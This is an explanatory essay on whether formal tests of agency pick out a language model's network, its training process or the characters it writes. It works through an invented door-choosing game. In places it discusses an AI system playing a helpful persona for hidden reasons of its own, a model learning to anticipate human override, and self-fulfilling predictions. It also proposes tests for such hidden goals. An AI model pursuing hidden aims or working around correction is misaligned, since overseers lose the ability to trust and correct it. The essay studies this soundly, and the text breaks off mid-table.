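# Formal tests for agency applied to language models: the character, the network, or neither

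## What are the network, the character and a formal test for agency?

In much of the writing on artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that pursues goals, meaning that it acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction. Between 2018 and 2024, three groups of researchers, each with members at the AI company DeepMind, published definitions of this idea precise enough to check. Each definition takes a description of how a system behaves and returns a verdict, or a number, on whether the system counts as an agent.

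Language models are an awkward case for formal tests of agency because the tests could apply to more than one system. One is the trained network, which predicts text. Another is the character who speaks and acts in that text, such as a helpful assistant or a pirate in a story. No published study seems to have applied the definitions to both and compared the results, so we have to infer the results from the definitions themselves.

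### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Its input is the context, meaning all the text it has received so far. Its output is an estimate, for every token in its vocabulary, of the probability that the token comes next. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) writes this as a conditional distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where each w is a token. To produce a story or an answer, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the network again on the longer context. The program repeats these steps until no more text is needed.

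Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe what happens in a single pass. The network turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and sends it through a stack of blocks. In every block, one layer brings in information from earlier tokens and another processes the result. A last step converts the final vector into next-token probabilities. The numbers that govern these steps are called weights. Each token gets its own pass through the same weights, which don't change during a conversation. The text grows, along with a store of intermediate results from earlier tokens. A chatbot can use a name that the user gave ten minutes ago because the name is in the context, even though the weights haven't changed.

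The weights come from training, which has two phases. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text and adjust the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. For the sentence "The answer is a question", they adjust the weights to make "answer" more probable after "The", "is" more probable after "The answer", and so on. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens the result to a very sophisticated autocomplete. The training procedure compares each of the network's predictions with the recorded token and then discards it, so the predictions never enter the text during pretraining.

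Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. The network generates a whole response, a human rater or another model scores it, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. This matters for agency because one would expect selection by results to produce goals, whereas pretraining scores each prediction only on accuracy, regardless of the text's later effects.

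### The network as a rule that generates characters

The best-known account of how the network and the character relate is *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous writer janus about networks trained purely on prediction. Its central comparison is between the network and the laws of physics. Those laws govern people with opposite aims and stones with no aims, and nobody concludes that the laws want anything. Conway's Game of Life is a simpler example. Cells on a grid switch on and off by a fixed rule, and a pattern called a glider moves across the grid, though the rule itself doesn't move. *Simulators* calls the network a simulator and the things it generates simulacra. A character is the usual example of a simulacrum, and janus writes that "none of these simulacra are the algorithm itself".

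There are two arguments for distinguishing the character from the network. The first is that a character may vanish when the scene changes, while the network continues exactly as before. The network would as readily continue a story about someone with the opposite aims, or write a plot that foils the character halfway through. So the character's goals are not the network's goals. The second argument answers people who accept this but hold that the network is still an agent, with the single goal of predicting well (or of playing roles). Such an agent ought to make its text easier to predict when it can, and ought to resist being switched off. Pretraining rewards neither behavior, because it never scores a prediction by its consequences. As janus notes, this second argument applies only insofar as training has produced a predictor, rather than something with another aim that happens to predict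 well.

Shanahan and colleagues adopt the same picture and add that the character, too, is less definite than it looks. They illustrate this with a game of twenty questions in which a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks questions about it, then gives up and asks for the answer. If the person regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it had never settled on one. In the same way, they argue, the network at any moment supports a distribution of characters consistent with the text so far, and further text narrows that distribution. They are blunter than janus about the simulator, writing that it "has no agency of its own, not even in a degraded sense". They infer this from how the network works rather than testing it, and they limit their discussion to networks that have had no reinforcement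 learning.

Commercial assistants go through a good deal of further training after pretraining, called post-training. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches the network to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant, which is the character users mainly talk to. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and in particular whether anything besides the Assistant has aims.

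### Four candidates and two doors

In an invented example, an ordinary computer program runs a text adventure, and a language model makes the choices for one character, Greta, a treasure hunter. The opening text says that Greta is after gold and that a chalk mark shows which of two doors has gold behind it. In each play, the program marks the left or the right door with equal probability. The text then breaks off at "Greta opens the door on the", and the next token, "left" or "right", is her choice. Suppose the network gives the marked door a probability of 90 per cent, whichever door that is.

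The first candidate for agency is the network with its weights fixed. Formally, it is a function f that maps every possible context to a distribution over the next token. Contexts about Greta's doors are a tiny part of its domain, which also includes tax forms and computer code.

A larger object is the network together with its training process. Training takes data and a scoring rule and returns weights, which determine f. Different data or a different scoring rule would give a different f. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason to include training. It argues that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

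The character policy is what remains of f when the text c that sets up Greta stays fixed and only the situation s varies:

π_c(d | s) = P(d | c, s)

Here d is the door. Greta's character policy is a table with two rows. With the mark on the left door she goes left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, and with the mark on the right door the numbers swap. (Where a choice takes several tokens to express, its probability is the product of theirs.)

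Last comes the pooled policy, an average over many characters, each with a weight w_c:

π_pool(d | s) = Σ_c w_c · π_c(d | s)

Suppose a second character, Otto, believes that the gold is cursed and opens the unmarked door 90 per cent of the time. If the investigator pools Greta and Otto with equal weights, their strong but opposite preferences cancel out, and each door gets 50 per cent, wherever the mark is. With three parts Greta to one part Otto, the marked door gets 70 per cent. The investigator chooses the weights, and each choice gives a different pooled policy. Something similar happens inside the network when the context leaves open who is speaking, as with the object in twenty questions, except that the text so far fixes the weights.

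Greta's table is the network f with part of its input held fixed, so everything in the table is already in f. Whether a test can distinguish the character from the network therefore depends on which inputs the test varies.

Philosophers who ask where a mind might be in a language model have a longer list of candidates. Beckmann and Butlin consider the piece of hardware, the model as it runs in one conversation, a chain of such runs that pass a conversation along, and combinations of these with a persona. These candidates differ mostly in what counts as the same mind over time. A policy is the same whichever chip does the arithmetic, so for tests that depend only on policies, the longer list largely reduces to the four candidates above.

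### Choices and goals in a causal graph

Two of the three definitions use causal graphs. A causal graph shows variables as points, with an arrow from one to another wherever the first directly influences the second. Greta's game needs three: S, the door with the mark; D, the door she opens; and T, whether she gets the treasure. An arrow runs from S to D, because the text tells her where the mark is. Arrows run from both S and D to T, because the program checks her door against the mark. Each variable has a probability distribution given the variables that point to it, and the product of these describes the whole game:

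P(s, d, t) = P(s) · P(d | s) · P(t | s, d)

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same three variables to model a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right.

An intervention sets a variable from outside and removes its factor from the product. Observing the variable take that value is different. In plays where Greta goes left without intervention, she finds gold 90 per cent of the time, because she mostly goes left when the mark is there. If someone overrides the network and forces "left" in every play, she finds gold in half of them, because the mark no longer affects where she goes.

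Forcing a door changes a variable's value, but one can also change a mechanism, the rule by which a variable depends on its causes. Suppose that from now on the program puts the gold behind the unmarked door. If Greta had already settled her door-opening policy, she couldn't adapt it to the new rule. For Kenton and colleagues, a mechanism intervention is a change of rule that the system has a chance to learn about before it settles its policy. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues give an example in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group. Mr Jones runs his sprinkler to keep the grass green, and he would probably water less if someone replaced the lawn with a kind of grass that needs less water. For a language model, the opening text can announce the new rule, or developers can retrain the network on plays under it. Which of the four candidates has a chance to change depends on which method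 is used.

A policy here is the rule that gives the probabilities of a decision from the information available when it is made, written P(d | s) for Greta. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, say 1 for gold and 0 for none. On this scale, Greta's expected utility is 0.9, a coin-tosser's is 0.5, and Otto's is 0.1, though Otto has a different utility function. A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with labels for decisions and utilities. Without the labels, the same three points and arrows could describe a sensor, a valve and a tank. A formal test of agency gives grounds for labelling one point "decision" and another "utility".

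The answer also depends on which variables the graph includes. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, even though he can still walk around his garden.

### The intentional stance and the three tests

The other ingredient comes from philosophy. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. One can trace the electricity through the machine (the physical stance), work from the program and assume it runs as designed (the design stance), or treat the machine as having information and goals and work out its best move (the intentional stance). To take the intentional stance, as Dennett (1981) explains in *True Believers*, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its place in the world and what it ought to want, and predicts that it will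 act to get what it wants. People can predict this way what a mouse will do when it sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another, without knowing anything about mouse brains. *Intentional Systems* presents the choice of stance as a practical matter, but *True Believers* makes the bolder claim that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively really is a believer. On that view, asking whether Greta or the network has goals means asking whose behaviour one can predict better by assuming goals.

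The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy were its actions to affect the world differently. The agent-device comparison in *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses Bayes' rule to infer whether a goal or a direct input-output rule better explains what a system has done. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), from MacDermott and colleagues, measures how much better than chance one can predict a policy by supposing that it pursues a given utility function. The last two explicitly try to formalize Dennett's stance. The adaptation test is less closely tied to the stance, and Kenton and colleagues say it can be read as either an elaboration of the stance or an alternative to it.

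It matters a great deal which candidate passes. If the love of gold belongs to Greta, replacing her opening text with Otto's removes it, and the same network heads for the other door. A goal that belonged to the network would survive the change, and Greta, Otto and the helpful assistant would all serve it to some extent. Marks and colleagues describe two extremes. In one, the network is a masked monster, a "shoggoth", that plays the Assistant for reasons of its own. In the other, the network is like an operating system, and the Assistant is a person inside the simulation it runs. From watching the Assistant behave well, developers can learn something about the thing that acts in the second case, but rather little in the first. A goal that belonged to the training process could come back each time developers trained a new network in the same way.

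Recent evidence suggests that something carries over between characters. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) placed characters from books and scripts in simulated story worlds and compared each decision with the model's choice without the persona. In three out of four cases, the model's default was already something the persona would accept. When the two differed, the model was more cautious than the persona. This is an influence of the network on the character, but the caution may be a habit rather than a goal. A model without an assigned persona may also simply be playing the Assistant, in which case the study compared two characters.

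## Would the policy change if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour to a change in the effects of its actions. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this test, because it would change them if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, because it would stay the same size if someone fitted a wider pipe. They turn this adaptation test into a procedure that uses the results of experiments on a system to identify the agents in it, along with each agent's decisions and goals.

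Their own examples include mice, thermostats and learning algorithms but no language models, so the verdicts on the network and on Greta are inferences.

### The mouse on the ice

In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Its new position is X. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

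D, X and U are object-level variables, which take a new value each time the mouse runs. Each has one mechanism variable, written as the same letter with a tilde. D̃ is the mouse's policy, X̃ is the slipperiness p, and Ũ is the cheese distribution q. Causal models usually treat mechanisms as independent, but Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between them. An arrow from Ũ to D̃ means that the mouse's policy depends on where the cheese tends to be.

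A mouse that goes right finds the cheese if it stays on course and the cheese is on the right, or if it slips and the cheese is on the left:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

Going left succeeds with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30 and going right with probability 0.70, so a mouse that likes cheese goes right. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that q = 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that knows this goes left. That change of policy is the evidence for the arrow from Ũ to D̃. Making the ice so slippery that p = 0.25 also swaps the probabilities, which gives an arrow from X̃ to D̃. Smaller changes may not reveal this dependence. With q = 0.6, going right still succeeds 55 per cent of the time, so the mouse keeps going right.

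To let the mouse learn of such changes, Kenton and colleagues imagine it running many times and adjusting its policy only between runs. A mechanism intervention applies to every run, while an object-level intervention affects a single run after the mouse has finished learning, such as putting the cheese on the left once. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) calls these pre-policy and post-policy interventions. One computes the first by changing the game and then working out what happens, and the second by working out what happens in the original game and then changing the result.

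### Terminal arrows

The mouse's policy responds to the ice as well as to the cheese, although presumably it cares only about the cheese. To tell the two apart, Kenton and colleagues use a structural mechanism intervention, which changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on its object-level causes:

Pr(V | Pa_V, do(Ṽ = ṽ)) = Pr(V | do(Ṽ = ṽ))

Here Pa_V stands for those causes, and "do" marks an intervention. For example, the experimenter could make cheese appear in front of the mouse half the time, wherever the mouse ends up. The slipperiness of the ice then makes no difference to the mouse's chances of getting cheese, so the mouse should stop adjusting its policy to the ice.

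An arrow from W̃ to Ṽ is terminal if it passes two checks. Ṽ must still respond to W̃ when W no longer affects anything, and Ṽ must stop responding to W̃ when V no longer affects anything. The arrow from the ice fails the first check, because the mouse ignores the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from the cheese is terminal. It passes the first check because U already affects nothing else in the graph. It passes the second because, if the ice carried the mouse to a random side whatever it chose, the mouse would have no reason to change its choice when the cheese moved.

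A terminal arrow points backward in time, from an outcome to the choice that leads to it. Kenton and colleagues say this matches Garrabrant's description of agents as ways for the future to influence the past, through the agent's model of the future.

### From experiments to agents

Two algorithms carry out the remaining steps. Algorithm 1 tests every pair of variables W and V, including mechanisms. It fixes all the other variables by intervention, sets W to two different values, and compares the resulting distributions of V. If the distributions differ for any choice of these values, it draws an arrow from W to V. It then runs the two checks on each arrow between mechanisms and labels the arrows that are terminal.

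Algorithm 2 identifies the agents from this graph. It labels a variable a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal arrow, a utility if its mechanism has an outgoing one, and chance otherwise. It gives the same colour to decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows, directly or through a chain, and each colour represents one agent. For the mouse, it finds one agent with the decision D and the utility U. In a system where X causes Y, Y causes Z and no mechanism responds to any other, it finds no agents.

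Theorem 1 says that if a system really is a game with agents in it, the two algorithms together recover that game exactly, under five assumptions:

1. Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
2. After any change to the mechanisms, every agent plays optimally in every situation.
3. An agent that has several equally good policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
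4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can replace any variable's mechanism with any deterministic function of its causes.

The algorithms can still find decisions when some of these conditions fail, but they may then also report decisions that aren't there. They still need the model to include a utility, or a variable on the path to it, that matters enough to shape the policy. They also need a change that would alter the best policy, and a way for the system to respond to it.

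Much of the philosophical argument depends on the fourth assumption, which amounts to saying that only decisions adapt for the sake of their effects. Someone who thinks that a species growing thicker fur in a cold climate adapts without deciding anything will reject this assumption, and the theorem gives them no reason to reconsider. It shows only that the procedure finds agents reliably if adaptation and agency always occur together.

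### The network with its weights fixed

Suppose an engineer rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues likewise count the reinforcement learning training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts once training ends.

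The same reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose the program in Greta's game starts putting the gold behind the unmarked door, while the opening text and the weights stay the same. The network still gives the marked door a probability of 90 per cent. No arrow enters D̃, and the algorithms report zero agents. The result would be the same for any game, because the network's function f doesn't change when its outputs have different effects.

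Two other works that share an author, Tom Everitt, with the one above count policies as agents more readily. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) grant that the utility of a frozen policy is "a kind of fiction", since the policy no longer receives any reward. They still treat it as an agent because it acts as if it were optimising its training reward, and this helps to predict what it will do. In their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, MacDermott and colleagues list both reinforcement-learning policies and the characters of language models as examples of agents. The three works may conflict less than they seem to, since the words "in general" leave room for frozen policies that detect changes while they run. A network that reads a new context for every choice could be one.

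### The network together with its pretraining

If considering how a thermostat was created can make it count as part of an agent, it's worth considering how a language model was created too. The natural graph for pretraining has four variables: the context C, the network's prediction D, the token Y that actually came next, and the loss L, which measures the prediction's error. One arrow runs from C to D, and another runs from C to Y because writers choose each word based on the words before it. D and Y each have an arrow to L. There is no arrow from D to Y, because the text existed before the network made its prediction. Everitt and colleagues draw supervised learning in much the same way, with a question in place of the context and a label in place of the next token.

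The mechanism D̃ is the function that training produces, so an experimenter intervenes on the other mechanisms and then retrains. Suppose that characters like Greta open the marked door in nine stories out of ten. The usual loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true token. If the network gives the marked door probability m, its expected loss is

−0.9 ln m − 0.1 ln(1 − m)

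This expected loss is lowest at m = 0.9, so an ideally trained network predicts the marked door 90 per cent of the time. If the loss were instead minus the probability, without the logarithm, the expected loss would be −(0.9m + 0.1(1 − m)), or −0.1 − 0.8m, which is lowest at m = 1. Developers who retrained with this rule would get a network that sends Greta to the marked door every time, so D̃ responds to L̃.

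This arrow is terminal because nothing depends on L, and because if the loss did not depend on the prediction, changing the loss would give training no reason to alter the network. D̃ also responds to Ỹ. If Greta's counterparts opened the marked door in only three stories out of ten, the best prediction under the usual loss would be 0.3. But that response disappears when the loss does not depend on the text, so the arrow from Ỹ isn't terminal. The algorithms identify a single agent, whose decision is the prediction and whose utility is predictive accuracy.

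A network in pretraining is an odd sort of agent because it can't affect the text it predicts, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls pretraining "consequence-blind" for this reason. The essay adds that the network isn't limited to the next token, because training optimises accuracy over the whole sequence and computation at one position can help with predictions at later ones. An agent can plan ahead in this sense without influencing what it predicts.

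The test is also easy to pass, since an image classifier passes for exactly the same reasons when its training is counted as part of the system. The result doesn't carry over to the finished network, whose weights won't change in response to a new loss unless someone trains it again.

Moving the gold shows that this agent has little to do with Greta's aims. If the program swaps the doors and developers retrain on the same stories, the network still puts 90 per cent on the marked door. Had the writers known about the new rule, they might have sent their treasure hunters to the other door, and a network trained on those stories would have favoured that door too, but the adaptation would have come through the writers. Algorithm 1 separates this route from a direct one by holding Ỹ fixed when it checks for a direct arrow from the gold to the network, and it finds no such arrow.

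A policy can also depend indirectly on the effects of its actions. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that optimises the clicks predicted by a user model, which is built from past data. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the user model would change, and so would the system's policy. They say that one can read this as goal-directed influence on the user. On the same reading, pretraining is indirectly sensitive to whatever influenced the people who wrote its text. For stories about gold, however, the writers are the agents whose choices adapt to the treasure.

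### Rewards for what the text does

A prediction can affect what it predicts. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a system that forecasts stock prices. If it predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week, and people trust it enough, the company may go bankrupt, and the system is rewarded for an accurate forecast. Their graph for this case has an arrow from the answer to the world. As a remedy, they describe the counterfactual oracle, which optimises its reward in an imagined world where nobody reads its answer.

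When text written by language models ends up in later training data, their predictions affect the text that models are trained to predict, and *How LLMs are and are not myopic* notes that its argument fails in this case. But this effect doesn't show that a model would adapt its policy if its predictions had different effects. Pretraining still doesn't reward a model for having shaped the text, so any pressure towards self-fulfilling predictions would have to arise less directly.

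Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to the effects of its actions when the reward depends on what the sampled text does. Suppose developers train the network on Greta's game, with a reward of 1 for gold and 0 for none. If the policy opens the marked door with probability m, its average reward is m, so the best value is m = 1. If the program then puts the gold behind the unmarked door and training starts again, the average reward is 1 − m, and the best value is m = 0. Pretraining on unchanged stories would have left m at 0.9 both times.

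Here the terminal arrow runs from the treasure to the policy, so the algorithms identify an agent whose utility is the gold. That goal goes beyond predicting well, and the text can serve it. The same method can reveal finer sensitivities, as in another of Kenton and colleagues' examples, where a person can override the system's action before it takes effect. The best policy generally depends on how the person overrides the action, so there is an arrow from the overriding mechanism to the policy. A language model trained under occasional correction by a person could learn to allow for the correction in the same way. In all these cases, though, it is the network plus its training that adapts.

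### Telling Greta about the gold

Greta can't retrain herself, but she can read about a change in her situation. Suppose the program swaps the doors, the opening text now says that the gold is behind the door without the mark, and the network gives the unmarked door a probability of 90 per cent. Whether Greta has passed the test depends on how we represent that sentence of the opening text in the causal diagram.

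One option is to draw it as an observation. The graph gets a new object-level variable K, for what the text says about the gold, with an arrow from K to Greta's choice. Her policy is then a single table:

| What the text says (K) | Mark on the left door | Mark on the right door |
|---|---|---|
| Gold is behind the marked door | left, 0.9 | right, 0.9 |
| Gold is behind the unmarked door | right, 0.9 | left, 0.9 |

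The table is the same before and after the swap. Greta has moved from one row to the other, just as she moves between columns when the mark changes sides. If the experimenter holds K fixed and changes only the program, her choices stay the same, so no arrow enters D̃ and there is no agent.

The other option is to treat the sentence as how Greta learns of a mechanism intervention. K then drops out of the graph, and the intervention changes T̃, the rule that determines whether a door yields treasure. Her policy D̃ is now a table with one row. That row changes when T̃ changes, so there is an arrow from T̃ to D̃.

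To test whether the arrow is terminal, one would also tell Greta that the program hands out gold at random, whichever door she opens, and then vary the odds. A treasure hunter has no reason to change doors when the odds change. If Greta keeps to her door, the arrow is terminal and she is an agent whose utility is the treasure. If she changes doors, she is responding to the wording rather than to the consequences, and the arrow does not count as terminal.

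*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) formalises the two options. It proves that any causal intervention breaks down into four basic kinds: fixing an object-level variable, fixing a mechanism, adding an object-level variable, and removing one. Drawing the sentence as an observation adds a variable, and drawing it as news of a new rule fixes a mechanism. The paper also allows an intervention to be visible to some agents and invisible to others. This suits the case well because the announcement reaches Greta before she settles her policy, but after training has settled the weights.

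### Observation or mechanism?

Nothing in the probabilities favours one drawing over the other. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, in effect move between them with a single equation:

π_σ(d | s) = π(d | s, σ)

The left side shows a separate policy for each known change σ in the environment, and the right side shows one policy that takes σ as an input. The paper is concerned with systems that adapt without retraining. For example, a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment has to allow for its effects from the first day.

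Applied consistently, the observation drawing leaves hardly any agents, even among people. Kenton and colleagues say that their test reliably classifies humans as agents, and that one can easily inform humans of a change in plain language. But if we draw every sentence a person hears as an observation, we could also describe that person by one fixed rule from everything they have ever heard to what they do next.

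Under the mechanism drawing, too many systems count as agents. For example, a thermostat might have a switch for "heating" and "cooling", which the installer sets to match the unit in the basement. If the switch counts as giving the thermostat information about a new mechanism, then the thermostat adapts and is an agent without any help from its designers.

Kenton and colleagues' treatment of a bandit algorithm gives some reason to think that a fixed network does not rule Greta out as an agent. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options, receives a reward, and learns which option gives the highest reward. In a graph of two rounds, the second round's policy responds to the first round's option and reward, which are object-level variables. Kenton and colleagues then remove those two variables, which leaves a direct arrow from the reward mechanism to the policy, and merge the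 mechanisms of the two rounds. The policy's response to an observation is now drawn as an arrow between mechanisms, so Algorithm 2 finds an agent. The program's code is the same throughout, but it counts as an agent because its choices adapt to past results, and the same could be true of Greta.

The bandit also suggests a better experiment than an announcement. Greta could play twenty rounds, with each result added to the text. After the program swaps the doors, the marked door is repeatedly empty, and the experimenter checks whether she tries the other one. An announcement might be false, in which case Greta would follow the text and miss the gold, whereas results tie her policy to what the program does.

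In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' summary of the paper, Roman Leventov objects that there is no clear boundary between object-level and mechanism variables. People can switch policy after a single event, he points out, whereas the formalism seems to assume that policies stay fixed within an interaction. Greta can also switch policy, even in the middle of a sentence. This counts against a simple yes or no about her, though she still differs from the thermostat with a switch. MacDermott and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree, with separate scales for speed, effectiveness and the range of changes. They probably place language models at the top of a hierarchy borrowed from Dennett, among agents that learn from others, because a prompt can teach them things. While the thermostat can adapt to only one change, Greta can adapt to any change that can be put into words, provided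 that the network works out the consequences correctly.

If she does pass, the character policy is what adapts towards gold, because the same announcement would send Otto to the marked door, away from the gold. The network makes it possible for either character to adapt, but the opening text determines what the character adapts towards.

A similar test can check whether the network has a goal of its own. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests telling a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asking it something complex about what they will do, such as which experiment they will run next and with what result, and checking whether it favours simple experiments. The experimenter then repeats the question but says that people will ignore the answer, which, in the terms of the adaptation test, cuts the prediction off from its effects. If the model favours simple experiments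 only when it is told that people will act on the answer, that would suggest something has the goal of making its predictions come true. It might still be hard to tell whether that goal belongs to the network or to a character who makes forecasts.

### How the algorithm counts agents

Algorithm 2 gives decisions the same colour when terminal arrows connect them through a shared utility. It does this regardless of who makes the decisions, which leads to some strange counts.

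Suppose Greta and her sister Hanna both open doors to fill a single family chest. Both policies respond to the chest for its own sake, so all their decisions get one colour and the sisters count as one agent. Kenton and colleagues report this failure in a game where a robot helps a person whose preferences it has to infer. The two share a utility, and the algorithm assigns every decision to one agent. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that each agent forms its own connected group. Kenton and colleagues hope that a future version will separate such partners, perhaps by looking at what each can remember. If each sister wanted gold in her own pocket, there would be two utilities and two agents, even though the sisters' characters were otherwise alike.

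The algorithm can also count a single character as two agents. Suppose Greta hunts for gold by day and plays chess in the evening, and neither activity affects the other. Her door choices connect only to the gold and her chess moves only to the game, so the algorithm reports two agents. Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption because, they argue, no experiment could distinguish one agent with two unconnected projects from two agents with one each. If the modeller added a variable for Greta's overall happiness, and her choices depended on it, the algorithm would report one agent, so the count depends on which variables the modeller includes.

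For language models, the same words can belong to one agent or to several. Suppose a network writes a story in which a merchant wants a high price and a customer wants a low one. The algorithm finds two agents in the story but only one in the graph for pretraining, where the network's predictions for both characters serve to lower a single total loss. The characters' conflicting goals make no difference in that graph, because predicting the merchant well doesn't interfere with predicting the customer well.

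The algorithm can also miss a character who acts through her reputation. Suppose Greta reviews each inn after her stay. The review comes too late to improve that stay, but an innkeeper who knows she reviews honestly will look after her better. Her comfort depends on her policy of reviewing honestly, not on any one review. Kenton and colleagues describe a game with this structure, in which one player's choice never affects her own utility, but her policy does, through its effect on the other player's policy. The algorithm classifies both her choice and her utility as chance variables. This gap could matter more for characters than for mice, since stories are full of threats, promises and grudges.

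### Characters who make mistakes

The theorem assumes optimal play, but Greta opens the wrong door one time in ten, which the best policy would never do. Writers often create characters who do far worse. The table below lists four invented characters and the chance that each opens the marked door before and after the announcement in the text that the gold has moved to the unmarked one.

| Character | Marked door, before | Marked door, after | Finds gold, after | Policy adapts? |
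|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greta, who wants gold | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | yes |
| Otto, who thinks the gold is cursed | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | yes |
| A drunkard who wants gold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| A stubborn man who wants gold but trusts only the mark | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | no |

Greta's occasional mistakes don't affect the result, because Algorithm 1 only checks whether the distribution changes, and a move from 0.9 to 0.1 is easy to detect. The theorem's guarantee no longer covers her, but the algorithm still identifies her as an agent. It doesn't identify the drunkard or the stubborn man as agents, although both are described as having the same desire as Greta. One could defend this result for the drunkard, whose choices have nothing to do with the gold, but it seems wrong for the stubborn man, who acts on a mistaken belief. He might pass a version of the test in which someone repaints the mark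 and he is willing to believe what he sees.

Another limit is that the algorithm marks the treasure as a utility for both Otto and Greta but doesn't record that he avoids what she seeks. A treasure hunter so confused that she always did the opposite of what would help her would produce the same graph as Otto.

The assumption about ties is also harder to maintain for language models. Algorithm 1 draws an arrow if two distributions differ at all. Random variation hides tiny differences in a mouse's behavior, but anyone who can read a network's probabilities can see that a new sentence in the context has moved the probability of a choice from 0.900 to 0.899. Such small shifts would almost certainly still occur when the text said that the doors made no difference. Applied literally, the check would then remove every terminal label, and no character in any language model would be an agent. The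 definition doesn't specify how large a change must be to count, so an experimenter would have to decide.

One way to grade adaptation is by regret, which Richens and Everitt define as the expected utility of the best policy minus that of the actual one. On a scale where gold is worth 1, Greta's regret is 0.1 both before and after the doors change, while the stubborn man's rises from 0.1 to 0.9. Richens and Everitt prove that a policy with low regret across a large enough range of known changes must contain an approximately correct causal model of its environment, and that when regret is small, the model's error grows in proportion to it. Their proofs cover decisions that don't alter the environment on the way to the outcome, such as Greta's choice of door, but not the mouse's slide across the ice. They also take the utility function as given, although regret depends on which one is used.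 Otto's regret is 0.9 before and after the change if utility is measured by gold, but 0.1 if it is measured by safety from the curse.

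## Is the behaviour better explained by a goal or by an input-output rule?

The agent-device comparison of Orseau and colleagues needs only a record of what the system received and what it did, whereas the adaptation test needs an experimenter who can change the effects of the system's actions. An observer calculates how probable the record would be if the system pursued a goal, and how probable it would be if the system followed an input-output rule. The ratio of these probabilities gives the odds that the system is an agent.

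The test compares two descriptions of the same physical thing, one using a goal and the other an input-output rule. Newton's laws predict the curved path of a falling stone directly, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near the setting" and "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" are about equally simple.

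### Two mixtures and a posterior

A device is any function that takes the history so far and returns a probability distribution over the next output. The observer doesn't know which device is at work, so it averages over all of them. If x is the sequence of inputs, y the sequence of outputs, and w_d the prior weight of device d, then

M_d(y | x) = Σ_d w_d · d(y | x)

To describe a system as an agent, the observer needs a utility function u and an environment in which to pursue it. From these it can calculate the best action at each step. Real agents make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They average over all values of ε from 0 to 1, which gives a policy π_u for each utility function, and then average over utility functions:

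M_g(y | x) = Σ_u w_u · π_u(y | x)

Each mixture gets a prior probability of one half. The halves cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x))

Simpler devices and goals get larger starting weights. In the most general version, a device or goal that takes ℓ bits to describe has a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, so ten extra bits make it initially about a thousand times less probable.

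### The triangle and the balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each balloon corresponded to one possible goal. A device could react only to the kind of cell in front of it and to its own last move. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion possible deterministic devices.

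Each result below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the whole trajectory, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Lower is better, and a lead of n nats means odds of eⁿ to 1.

| What the triangle does | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
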